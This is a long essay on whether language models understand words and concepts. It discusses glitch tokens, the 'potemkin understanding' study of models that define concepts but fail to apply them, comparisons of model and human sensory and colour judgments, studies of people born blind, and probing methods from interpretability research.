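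SolidGoldMagikarp was the name of a Reddit user who posted very often in a forum where people count upwards together. OpenAI probably built the vocabulary from text that included the forum, so the name was frequent enough to become a single token. The text it then used to train the model contained almost none of those posts, so training barely adjusted the token's embedding, and the model received an index number that carried almost no information. OpenAI's later vocabularies don't include this token, but researchers have found other barely trained tokens in newer models.

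Glitch tokens are good evidence that what a text-only model knows about a word comes from the word's use in text. They also show how much the model's input differs from a reader's. A person who has never seen "SolidGoldMagikarp" can copy it letter by letter and guess that it has something to do with gold. A model can do much the same with most invented words, because the tokeniser splits them into familiar pieces. A glitch token has no such pieces, so including one in Sotala's conversation with Claude would have been a useful test. If Claude had described the texture and temperature of a token that hardly ever appeared in its training data, the imitation reading would have looked much stronger.

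### Explaining a rhyme scheme and breaking it

A model can also define an ordinary concept correctly and then fail to apply it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "potemkin", after the fake villages said to have hidden rural Russia's poverty from Catherine the Great.

Their main example is about poetry. GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme, the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then had to fill in the last word of the third line of a short ABAB poem, whose other lines ended in "out", "frost" and "lost". GPT-4o wrote "soft". When asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly said no.

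The model could state both the rule and the fact about sounds needed to follow it, but it didn't combine them when it filled in the blank. "Soft" suits a cat and sounds a little like "frost" and "lost", so perhaps the model chose it because it fit the surrounding words, but one answer isn't enough to establish that. The example does show that the mistake wasn't simply due to a text-trained model being unable to hear rhymes.

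Mancoridis and colleagues give further examples from GPT-4o. It wrote that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third, but then gave 4 as the missing side of a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, although 4 and 2 add up to only 6. It also wrote that a haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables, but then filled in the start of a first line ending in "man" with "Old", which made the line two syllables long.

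### The keystone argument

Exams use a few questions to test whether a person understands a whole subject. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this works because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question exposes the mistake.

They define this formally. Let X be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function f that labels each string in X as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone is a minimal set of strings S such that any f in F_h that agrees with f* on all of S must be f* itself. A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation agrees with f* on a keystone but differs from it elsewhere.

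Here is an invented example with three interpretations that people might have and one that only a model has:

| Is this a haiku? | Correct rule | A person who thinks it is 5-8-5 | A person who accepts any three lines | A model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-7-5, about rain | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 5-8-5, about rain | no | yes | yes | no |
| 5-7-5, about cats | yes | no | yes | no |

For these people, the second poem alone is a keystone, since only someone with the correct rule will reject it. The model also rejects it, but follows an odd rule that haikus can't be about cats, so it gets the third poem wrong. An exam designed around human mistakes would not include the third poem. So exam results are reliable evidence of a model's understanding only if models misunderstand things in the same ways people do.

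The argument is valid, but it oversimplifies people by treating every answer they give as the output of a fixed interpretation, with no room for slips. Under the strict definition, a model that has passed the keystone has potemkin understanding if it gives even one wrong answer. It is therefore more useful to ask how often models go wrong, and on what.

### What the seven models got wrong

To measure this, Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones. They chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, such as the haiku, the slant rhyme and the paradox; 9 notions from game theory, such as the zero-sum game; and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models defined each concept, and 94.2% of the 224 definitions were correct. Where a model's definition was correct, the researchers looked at how it did on three tasks:

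- **Classifying.** The model had to say whether an example was a true instance of the concept. The examples included recent competition poems, games written by doctoral students in economics, and 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. For the posts, the right answer was the majority view of three psychologists.
- **Generating.** The model had to write an instance that met extra conditions. For a literary technique, it might have to write about friendship, use dialogue and include the word "gravity".
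- **Editing.** The model had to change or complete an example so that it became, or stopped being, an instance of the concept.

The published "potemkin rate" is the share of these questions that a model got wrong, except that for classifying it is twice that share. A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions gets about half of them wrong, so doubling gives it a rate of 1. For generating and editing, the rate is simply the share of wrong answers. The table undoes the doubling:

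| Model | Classifying, published rate | Classifying, wrong | Generating, wrong | Editing, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 0.57 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 33% | 62% | 52% |
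| All | 0.55 | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

Doubling the error rate is a reasonable way to compare the models with guessing, which would get half the answers wrong. An error rate of 27.5% is more than halfway from a perfect score to guessing. But critics complain that the doubling makes the figures look larger, and a reader who takes 0.55 to mean that 55% of the answers were wrong will think the models did worse than guessing. The published numbers also make classifying look like the hardest task, although the models made the fewest errors on it.

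Results varied widely between subjects. In game theory, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every generating task, but each model had only nine of these, and some were hard. One type asked for a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse, and sometimes no number could appear twice. Someone who understands Pareto optimality could fail that task without pencil and paper. On the psychological biases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes in generating or editing examples, but it disagreed with the psychologists on 31% of the classifications. Whether a stranger's post shows "naive cynicism" is partly a matter of judgement, and the three psychologists whose majority decided the answer may have split two to one. Some of the measured errors are therefore weak evidence of misunderstanding.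 The triangle is much better evidence, because the task required almost nothing beyond the rule that the model had just stated.

### People who can define but not apply

The argument assumes that a person who can define a concept can also use it. This isn't always true, since students can memorise definitions and types of problem for an exam and then get stuck on a new case. Mancoridis and colleagues partly concede this, saying that we might not believe a student understands the quadratic formula until we have seen the student apply it a few times. So they also tried keystones that required a correct definition and up to four correct classifications. Models that passed these did only modestly better on further questions.

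That answers the worry that the keystones are too small, but not the worry about how people would do, because the study didn't give people the same tasks. Its evidence that people would do better is a selection of mistakes that its authors think nobody who understood the concept would make. This is believable for the triangle, but a selection of striking failures doesn't show how often people would fail at the other tasks. *CORE* (2025) has the same limitation. It reports that when models failed a mathematics exercise, they could usually still recite the definition of the concept involved, but many students who fail an exercise could do that too.

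*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) compares people and models on a different task. Both solved puzzles in which coloured grids change according to a hidden rule, and stated the rule in words. Of the 2,456 rules that people gave, 90% captured the intended idea, 5% were correct without capturing it and 5% were wrong. For the models' 914 rules, the shares were 75%, 17% and 8%. The models were wrong only slightly more often than people, but were over three times as likely to give a correct rule that missed the intended idea. In these unintended rules, the models used noticeably fewer words about objects than in their intended ones, while people did not. These results support the most important premise of the keystone argument, that models and people go wrong in different ways, but not the claim that people never have a gap between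 stating a concept and using it.

### Does a model agree with itself?

A model that consistently uses "slant rhyme" to mean something else has the wrong concept, but one whose usage changes from one question to the next may have no settled concept. To distinguish these cases, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to produce five true and five false instances of each of the 32 concepts. In a separate query, they showed each model its own example and asked whether it was an instance of the concept. This checks only whether a model's answers are consistent, so it doesn't require experts or a correct answer.

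The published incoherence scores are also doubled. Halving them shows that the models gave contradictory answers 11% of the time on average. GPT-4o did so 32% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 30.5%, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did so only 1.5% and 2% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that potemkins come from incoherence and not only from mistaken concepts. This explanation is convincing for GPT-4o, but R1 rarely gave contradictory answers and still failed 52% of the editing tasks. A model could be consistent but wrong if it applied the same mistaken idea of a slant rhyme every time.

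Models did worse on a harder version of the test. The researchers took exam questions that a model had answered correctly, asked it to write and answer related questions, and then asked it to grade its answers. They also had it write subtly wrong answers and grade those. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly answered that they were third cousins, and then marked its answer wrong. Across the nine models, the grades differed from the expected grades 31% of the time, or 0.62 after doubling. The reasoning models had no clear advantage on this test. The rate was 33% for o3-mini and 25% for R1, compared with 19% for DeepSeek-V3, R1's non-reasoning relative.

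Mancoridis and colleagues call these figures a lower bound on misunderstanding, because the test misses cases where a model gives a wrong answer and then approves it. This assumes that every disagreement reveals a misunderstood concept. Some disagreements could have other causes, such as an ambiguous question, an arithmetic slip or a deliberately "wrong" answer that is actually correct, so the figures are better read as rates of self-contradiction.

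### Gaps in both directions

Two studies from 2024 had already found signs of a similar mismatch. In one, which Ananya describes in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, GPT-4 and other models often failed to answer questions about text that an AI had generated. In the other, Erik Arakelyan and colleagues tested whether models recognised that one sentence follows from another. For example, "There were beads of perspiration on his brow" implies that sweat built up on the man's face. The researchers kept only the sentences that the models had judged correctly, and then reworded the conclusion without changing its meaning. On sentences from outside the training data, the models changed up to 58% of their decisions. For anyone who holds that a concept is its role in inference, this is stronger evidence against understanding than a bad definition would be,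 because inferences that depend on a concept shouldn't change with the wording.

All the models with published potemkin rates were at least a year and a half old by October 2026, so the rates don't measure current systems. The data are public, and at least the classifying test would be easy to repeat. Work published in 2026 suggests that the gap hasn't disappeared but varies a great deal between models and tasks.

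*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares models' answers about people's mental states with how they apply that knowledge. For example, a model might correctly answer that a shopper doesn't know the milk in a sealed carton is sour, yet predict that she will complain instead of buying it. On SimpleToM, a benchmark that separates these two kinds of question, a Llama model answered 99.4% of the mental-state questions correctly but only 27.5% of those about behaviour and judgement. The other models had smaller gaps on that benchmark, the smallest being 21 points. On another benchmark, OpenToM, no gap was larger than 8.5 points, and on a third, one of the Qwen models did better at applying than at stating. Intervening on the models closed part of the gap. A model whose gap closes in this way probably had some of the ability already but wasn't using it, rather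 than lacking the concept.

*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) found that models could tell when a software term appeared in the wrong context but were unreliable at judging definitions that used the right context. They sometimes missed what a definition left out and sometimes rejected a correct one. Producing a good definition and recognising one are evidently different skills for these models, so the 94.2% figure for correct definitions may overstate even their grasp of definitions. The paper attributes the unreliability to training on next-word prediction, which it says rewards co-occurrence over meaning. The test results fit that explanation but can't confirm it, since many other accounts of what a network learns would also predict unreliable judgements.

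### What comes to a model's mind

Psychologists also study concepts through free association, which, unlike definitions and exercises, has no correct answers. They give people a cue word and record the first words that come to mind. Researchers usually build association networks from the averages over many people, called free-association norms. Katherine Abramski and colleagues applied this method to language models in the "LLM World of Words". They gave three models the more than 12,000 cue words from a large human study, the Small World of Words, so that researchers can build the same kind of network for people and models and compare them.

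Such a comparison can show whether "salt" leads to "pepper" as readily in a model's answers as in people's. But even a perfect match would be weak evidence of understanding. A model could answer "haiku" with "syllables" as often as people do and still write a haiku whose first line has two syllables instead of five. A mismatch would also be hard to interpret, because a model asked "what comes to mind?" may be imitating the lists people write in response to that question. This is a simpler form of the imitation reading of Sotala's transcript.

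Asking for a concept's properties gives a little more information than asking for any associated word. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two such experiments with 21 models, using abstract concepts. The models listed fewer properties to do with inner states, and more abstract properties, than people had. Their lists correlated very poorly with people's but well with one another's, and larger models were no closer to people. When the models rated concepts instead of listing properties, they showed a reasonable grasp of the same categories. The listing task hadn't brought out this knowledge, so the lists don't establish that models leave out feelings because they have none. Sotala's prompt had the opposite effect, leading Claude to produce inner qualities for things as different as Finland and the number 26.

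### Haikus and elms

Most of the literary and game-theory concepts in the potemkin study are unusually well suited to testing language models because examples of them, such as haikus, sonnets and tables of payoffs, can be written down in full. A model trained on text has processed many actual haikus, but only descriptions of elms. Its lack of sight and touch therefore can't explain all its failures with haikus, although syllables and rhymes do depend partly on sound. This makes a gap between definition and use stronger evidence that a model doesn't understand a concept than it would be for trees or colours.

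For the same reason, success on a text-only test would show less about elms than about haikus. A model that never misclassified a haiku would have shown that it can apply the word to haikus themselves. In a text-only test about elms, the model can only compare descriptions with other descriptions. It might infer that a tree whose leaves have lopsided bases is more likely to be an elm than a beech, and get every such question right. After listening to two botanists for enough years, Bender and Koller's octopus could in principle do the same, but this would not persuade people who deny that its words refer to anything. If a model's use of "elm" matched its definition, that would therefore remove a reason to doubt that it understands elms, but it would not establish what connects the model's word to the trees.

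A gap between how a model describes a word and how it uses it also doesn't show that the word fails to refer. If a model inherits the reference of its words from human usage, then GPT-4o was talking about haikus both when it defined them and when it failed to complete one. That is why its answer, "Old", was a mistake. It would not have been one if "haiku" had meant nothing in GPT-4o's output, or had meant any three-line poem.

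## How models' word knowledge compares with that of sighted and blind people

People learn part of what they know about elms by seeing and touching them. To find out how much of that knowledge models have picked up from text, researchers ask models and people the same questions and compare the answers. People born blind are a useful second comparison because they have never seen red but usually know that strawberries are red.

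### Ratings and correlations

Most of these studies use one of two methods. In the first, people rate words, for example by saying how strongly they experience a rose by smell. Psychologists call the published averages norms. Researchers then ask a model for the same ratings and calculate a correlation, which is 1 if the two sets rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose people rate the smell of coffee 5, soap 4, grass 3 and brick 1, and a model rates them 3, 2.5, 2 and 1. The rank correlation is 1 because both put the words in the same order, even though the model rated the first three lower than people did.

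In the second method, people judge how similar each pair of things in a set is. Researchers then correlate these judgments with a model's similarities for the same pairs, which can come from its answers or from the cosines between its vectors.

People disagree with one another too, so a correlation between a model's judgments and people's means little unless we know how well people agree. It also matters whether that agreement is measured between individuals or against the group average. Averaging over many people removes individual quirks, so a model can match the average better than a typical person does.

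### Eighteen ways to rate a flower

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, used two sets of norms. The Glasgow Norms contain ratings of 5,553 English words by 829 people, and the Lancaster Norms contain ratings of about 40,000 words by 3,500 people. The two sets share 4,442 words. Together they gave the researchers 18 dimensions to compare:

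| Group | What people rated |
|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | how good or bad, exciting, large, masculine or feminine, concrete and easy to imagine the thing is, and how much control the word makes them feel |
| Sensory | how strongly they experience it by touch, hearing, smell, sight, taste and sensations inside the body |
| Motor | how strongly they experience it through actions of the legs, arms, mouth, torso and head |

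The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The researchers first asked how strongly the model itself experienced each word through the senses, but got the reply that it had no body. They then asked how strongly "human beings" experience each word. The answers are therefore evidence of the models' knowledge about people.

For all four models, correlations with human ratings were significantly lower on the sensory and motor dimensions than on the others. GPT-4's correlation was 0.93 for both concreteness and how good or bad a thing is. But its correlations for touch (0.76) and actions of the arms (0.66) were higher than those for excitement (0.64) and control (0.63).

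The researchers also compared the models with individual people. They asked whether a model agreed with a person less than two people agreed with each other. This table counts the dimensions on which they found no evidence that it did:

| Dimensions | GPT-4 | The other three models together |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
| Sensory | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Motor | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

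The study's title fits the other three models much better than it fits GPT-4. On taste, GPT-3.5 agreed with people less than people agreed with each other, by 2.79 standard deviations, while the gap for GPT-4 was only 0.05. GPT-4's one large gap was on hearing, at 1.11.

Looking at one dimension at a time can miss how they combine. Pasta and roses may both have a strong smell, but pasta is more like noodles when taste and appearance are also considered. So Xu and colleagues also compared the distances between words across all the dimensions in a group at once. By this measure, OpenAI's models were only slightly less like people on the sensory dimensions than on the non-sensorimotor ones, but much less like them on the motor dimensions. Google's models were much less like people on both the sensory and motor dimensions than on the non-sensorimotor ones.

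Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the poor motor results. People may seldom write about which parts of the body they use, or this knowledge may depend on having a body. The ratings would be the same in either case. If the first explanation is right, training the model on more explicit descriptions of movement would fix the problem without giving it a body.

The four models date from 2023. *The Grounding Gap* tested 21 models, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, by having them rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions such as colour, taste or smell, emotion and time. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings, against an estimated ceiling of 0.89, and larger models generally did better. In the property-listing experiments described earlier, none of these models scored above 0.37.

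### Did pictures make the difference?

GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had learned from text alone. Xu and colleagues used this difference to estimate the effect of training on images. They calculated from the human ratings how closely each dimension is tied to sight. The correlation was 0.69 for ease of imagining and 0.01 for taste. GPT-4 and Gemini improved most over the text-only models on the dimensions most closely tied to sight. The link to sight accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's over PaLM 2. The models with image training also did better on touch, perhaps because seeing an object and handling it both give information about its shape.

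This suggests that training on pictures helps, but GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in other ways too, and OpenAI has not published enough about either model to separate the causes. GPT-4's taste ratings were also much closer to people's than GPT-3.5's were, which pictures can't easily explain. Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, which processes only text, performed about as well as GPT-4. If that result holds, pictures can help a model get these ratings right but aren't required.

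*Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives another reason to doubt that images caused GPT-4's improvement. GPT-4's correlation with human judgments was higher than the average of two earlier models by 0.15 for colours, 0.16 for both pitch and taste, and 0.14 for consonants. If images had caused the improvement, it should have been largest for colours.

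### Colour words and colour codes

Colour is a convenient test because vision scientists have measured it thoroughly. CIELAB is a colour space designed so that the distance between two points roughly matches how different the colours look. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared CIELAB with the representations of 18 English colour words in three early language models. To place each word in CIELAB, they took 330 colour samples that 51 English speakers had named and averaged the positions of those called "red", "olive" and so on. To get the models' representations, they put each word into simple sentences such as "the skirt is red" and averaged the activations.

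The similarities between colours in BERT, one of the models, had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.24 with those in CIELAB at the best layer. This means that, given two pairs of colours, the BERT and CIELAB similarities rank the same pair as more alike about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Shuffling the colours removed the correlation, so the activations do reflect how colours look, but only weakly.

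Abdou and colleagues also trained a linear map to predict a colour's CIELAB position from the model's vectors. They scored it by how much more of the variation it explained than the same map did with shuffled colours. BERT reached 0.76 and ELECTRA, another of the models, 0.78. The map can use whichever parts of the vectors concern colour and ignore the rest, so these scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier 0.24. They conclude that large-scale training captures colour space "markedly better" than simple methods do. Their figures show a smaller advantage, since an older kind of word vector scored 0.23 on the first test and 0.72 on the second.

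Warm colours fitted better than cool ones, and words that often occur in fixed combinations fitted worse. The vectors therefore seem to combine information about how colours look with habits of speech. Williams's proposed experiment on geometry and performance is meant to separate the two.

Marjieh and colleagues asked models for similarity judgments directly, in six sensory domains. The way the prompt described the stimuli differed a great deal between domains, and the results differed with it:

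| Domain | How the prompt described the stimuli | Best model's correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | frequency in hertz | 0.92 |
| Loudness | decibels | 0.89 |
| Colour | hex codes | 0.89 |
| Consonants | phonetic symbols | 0.57 |
| Taste | names, such as "quinine" | 0.54 |
| Timbre | names of instruments | 0.42 |

A hex code gives the amounts of red, green and blue light on a screen, so #FF0000 means full red and nothing else. The three highest correlations all come from domains where the prompt gave the model measurements. For loudness, the stimuli were eight tones between 71.1 and 74.6 decibels, and a program that just subtracted one number from the other might do well. Each prompt also contained three pairs with real human ratings, to show the model the format. (The low figure for consonants is less of a failure than it looks, because two halves of the human group agreed with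 each other at only 0.46.)

Listeners hear two notes an octave apart, where one has twice the frequency of the other, as more alike than some notes that are closer together. The models' similarity ratings also rose at exactly one octave, which subtraction can't explain. A model could have learned this from text alone, because writing about music often mentions octaves.

GPT-4 also named colours differently in different languages. Russian speakers divide what English speakers call blue into *siniy* and *goluboy*, a lighter blue. When prompted in Russian with the same hex codes, GPT-4 used both words, though it called fewer samples *siniy* than Russians did. In English it overused "turquoise", its usual name for 46 of 330 samples, compared with 15 for people. GPT-4 could give these answers without having seen any colours, because people who look at screens have written down many times which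 words go with which codes.

Marjieh and colleagues draw a careful conclusion. They imagine explorers who reach a planet whose inhabitants have gone, leaving only an archive of text, and who want to know what the inhabitants could perceive. A model's score is a lower bound on how much the archive would reveal. That is a fact about text, and it holds whether or not the model understands anything. (Strictly, it holds for the earlier models, since GPT-4 had images too.)

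### Matching 93 colours without their names

To correlate two tables of similarities, a researcher must first specify which rows correspond. In *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024) instead gave an algorithm two tables of differences between 93 colours, one from people and one from a model, and had it find the pairing from the numbers alone.

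If Dᵢⱼ is the difference between colours i and j for people, and D′ₖₗ is the difference between colours k and l for the model, the algorithm looks for weights Γ that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

The weight Γᵢₖ measures how strongly the algorithm matches the people's colour i with the model's colour k. The sum is small when colours that are far apart in one table are matched with colours equally far apart in the other. The researchers used the colour names only after the matching, to count how many colours the algorithm had matched with the same colour in the other table.

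The human table came from 426 people with typical colour vision. The researchers compared it with tables from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which received the colours as hex codes, and with distances in two standard colour spaces:

| Compared with people's judgments | Correlation | Colours matched, out of 93 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 85 |
| LAB colour space | 0.71 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11 |
| RGB colour space | 0.60 | 5 |
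| Guessing | | 1 |

GPT-4's judgments correlate with people's only slightly better than the LAB colour space does, but GPT-4 does far better at the matching. A table can correlate well with people's judgments if it gets the broad groups right, with reds like other reds and unlike blues, even if the arrangement within each group is wrong. Matching individual colours requires the finer arrangement too. The matching result also makes it unlikely that GPT-4 was simply computing distances from the codes in one of these two spaces, since neither would have produced 85 matches.

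However, GPT-3.5's mismatches were usually between similar colours, and the count doesn't distinguish these from larger mismatches.

This is the four-hue puzzle with 93 hues, and human colour judgments are uneven enough that it can be solved. The result doesn't answer Newman's objection, because the researchers chose both tables and already knew that both concerned colour. It also doesn't test the word "red", because the prompts contained codes rather than colour names. When the researchers showed patches of colour to a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, its judgments matched people's slightly less closely than GPT-4's had with the codes.

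Codes are also more exact than anything people normally say. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* used the same algorithm to compare people's visual judgments of materials with their verbal descriptions. The two matched on broad categories but not on individual items. So even sighted people's descriptions can lose detail that they see, and a model that learns from such descriptions has little chance of recovering it.

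### From a definition to a concept

In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, a different group, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), tested Llama 3 70B, an openly available model trained only to predict text. They gave it descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and had it supply the word. With 24 worked examples in the prompt, it gave exactly the right word 89% of the time. They used the model's activations just before the answer as its representation of the concept. Using descriptions avoids the ambiguity of single words such as "bat", which can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment.

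For a standard set of word pairs, the similarities between these representations correlated at 0.78 with people's ratings of how alike the words were. The correlation was 0.46 for older word vectors, partly because words that are associated but not alike, such as "coffee" and "cup", can also have similar vectors. The representations also predicted how people rate things on 52 scales, such as the speed of animals. The median correlation was 0.82, and the worst result was for the age of clothing.

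In the hardest test, people had looked at pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out. The model's representations predicted their choice 52% of the time. Guessing would give 33%, and the best possible score was about 68% because people disagreed with each other. The predictions were worst when people had chosen by colour or texture. Brain scans of people looking at the objects gave a similar result. The model's representations predicted activity in many visual areas, but in the earliest ones, which process simple visual information, representations built from people's similarity judgments explained more of the activity.

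Xu and colleagues see this as support for Piantadosi and Hill's view that meaning lies in the relations between concepts. It is better support than word vectors gave, because similarity and position on a scale are closer to what people know about things than co-occurrence is. However, it doesn't test inference. Xu and colleagues also caution that a model may not use these representations when it writes ordinary text. That would be consistent with the gap between a model's ability to define a haiku and its ability to complete one.

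### Bears, cows and strawberries

Xu and colleagues point out that people born blind also differ most from sighted people in their knowledge of colour. In the classic study, *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 people born blind and a sighted comparison group to order animals by size and height and sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* gives an example of how the groups differed: both agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted group judged bears to be larger than cows.

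Apart from colour, the two groups agreed substantially. Blind people's mistakes suggested that they had worked out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived. Someone who knows that bats are mammals, for example, can infer that they have fur. The results for colour are evidence against the alternative explanation, that blind people remembered what sighted people had told them. Kim and colleagues found that sighted people could put colour into words most easily, so blind people who relied on remembered descriptions should have known colour best. Instead, the groups disagreed most about colour.

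People also don't always use the colour knowledge they have. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study by Connolly and colleagues in which all but a few blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruits and vegetables. But colour had little to do with how they sorted the same foods into groups. The models in *The Grounding Gap* showed a somewhat similar pattern. They could rate a word for emotion when asked, but when they listed properties freely, they mentioned emotions and inner states much less often than people did.

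The differences between blind and sighted people are greatest for animals. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* found that the two groups agreed more about the similarity of places, such as a swamp and a bay, than about that of mammals or birds. They agreed least about birds. This may reflect how sighted people think about animals as much as how blind people do. Sighted people in industrial societies tend to compare animals by their looks, while experts and people who live closer to nature rely more on how animals behave and where they live. In the 2025 study *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind participants listed fewer perceptual features for animals than sighted participants did. They also mimed animals less often, but mimed things that people handle, such as bananas, just as often.

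Brain studies suggest that people can store such knowledge in more than one way. In *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain*, Wang and colleagues (2020) looked for brain regions that support knowledge of objects' colours. Some regions did so only in sighted people, but one in the left anterior temporal lobe did so in both sighted and blind people, so it can hold colour knowledge acquired without sight. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts* found that part of the brain kept its specialised response to living things in people born blind, although their judgments about living things differed from those of sighted people.

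Blind people also talk about how things look, which psychologists have called "verbalism". *Lexical References to Sensory Modalities in Verbal Descriptions of People and Objects* (Chauvey, Hatwell and colleagues, 2012) mentions some earlier studies which reported that people born blind refer to visual qualities more than to sounds or textures. A blind man who says that his mother has red hair is passing on a fact he learned from other people, not confabulating. If he said that the red looked vivid when he saw it, he would be using the same vocabulary to make a false claim about his own experience.

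### One sense missing, or all of them

If nobody could understand "red" without having seen it, people born blind couldn't understand it either. But an adult born blind knows that red is closer to orange than to blue, that ripe strawberries are red and that red can't be heard. Few people would say that she knows only how the word is associated with other words. She may lack something that sighted people have when they think of red, but she understands the word well enough to learn from what others say about red, argue about it and be wrong about it. So the fact that a model has never seen red doesn't by itself show that it doesn't understand the word.

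Being able to do without any one source of contact with the world when the others are present doesn't show that a system could do without contact altogether. In the six-word dictionary from the discussion of Harnad, a learner who has met everything it describes except one thing can always work out the missing word from the other five, but a learner who has met none of them can't work out any of the words.

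A person born blind still has many connections other than sight between words and things. She has held strawberries while someone told her they were red, so she connects the word "red" with things she has touched, even though touch can't tell her their colour. She knows from hearing and smell what it is to perceive a quality at a distance, and can think of colour as another such quality. When she misunderstands a word, someone can correct her by handing her the object, whereas a text-only model receives any corrections as more text or as a score.

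Blindness also changes more than sensory input. According to *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, the part of the brain that normally handles vision responds to language in people born blind, and they may understand unusually complex sentences better than sighted people do. These differences make it risky to infer what vision contributes to sighted people by studying people born blind.

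Models also learn from far more language than people do. Xu, Peng and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text. If a model gets colour similarities right after training on that much text, this shows that the text contains the information, but not that a blind child could learn it from the amount of language encountered in childhood.

Unlike a person born blind, GPT-4 has processed pictures of red things, but it has no sense of touch. Evidence from blindness bears most directly on text-only models, and even that comparison is limited, because blind people have other senses and these models have none.

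Nobody has studied a person whose only contact with the world is text. The imaginary Izzy, who grew up in a sensory deprivation chamber, still has a human brain and wants to get out. Text-only models are the only real examples of learning from text alone, but they can't be evidence that understanding needs no other contact with the world, because whether they understand anything is the question.

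More testing may not settle whether text-only models are missing something. Trott points out in *Language models and the ineffable* that researchers have to put any test of such a model into words. If they can express the knowledge they are testing for in words, a model could in principle have learned it from words, possibly by a route quite unlike a person's, so passing the test would leave the question open. Some things are hard to put into words, such as what a particular face looks like. English speakers are much less consistent in naming smells than in naming colours, but the Jahai, a hunter-gatherer people, name smells as consistently as they name what they see. A model's poor ratings for smell could therefore be due partly to English, and not only to its inability to smell.

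A model's failure is a little more informative, since it shows that the model lacks or can't access something people know. But how closely judgments of colour match those of sighted people is a poor guide to whether there is any experience of colour behind them. Kawakita and colleagues also collected judgments from 257 people with red-green colour blindness, and these correlated relatively poorly with all the others, including those of people with typical vision. People with red-green colour blindness still see colours, though not the same range, so their low correlation doesn't mean that they have no experience of colour. For the same reason, we can't conclude from GPT-4's high correlation that it has such experience.

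## What interpretability shows about how concepts are represented

GPT-4's colour judgments could match people's because it has something like a map of colour, or because it has stored a very large number of comparisons. Researchers can't tell which from its answers alone. Interpretability researchers try to find out by recording and changing the activations a network computes. They can do this far more thoroughly with a language model than with a brain, since they can repeat a run exactly and alter any number in it.

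### Probes, autoencoders and interventions

Probing tests whether activations contain a particular piece of information. A researcher collects texts that have some property, such as mentioning a politician, and texts that lack it, then runs them through the model and records the activations at one layer. A program looks for a list of weights w and a number b such that w·x + b is positive when the activation vector x came from a text with the property, and negative when it didn't. If this formula, called a probe, also sorts new texts correctly, the activations contain information that separates the two groups. The researcher has to choose the groups carefully, because if none of the contrasting texts mention people, the probe may detect people in general rather than politicians.

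A probe of this kind can only draw a flat boundary through the space of activations. A small neural network used as a probe can find information that a flat boundary can't separate, but it may compute much of the result itself. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a sceptic who compares this with finding jet streams in a climate model. A program with enough background knowledge can locate them from the model's numbers, although no variable in the model stands for a jet stream.

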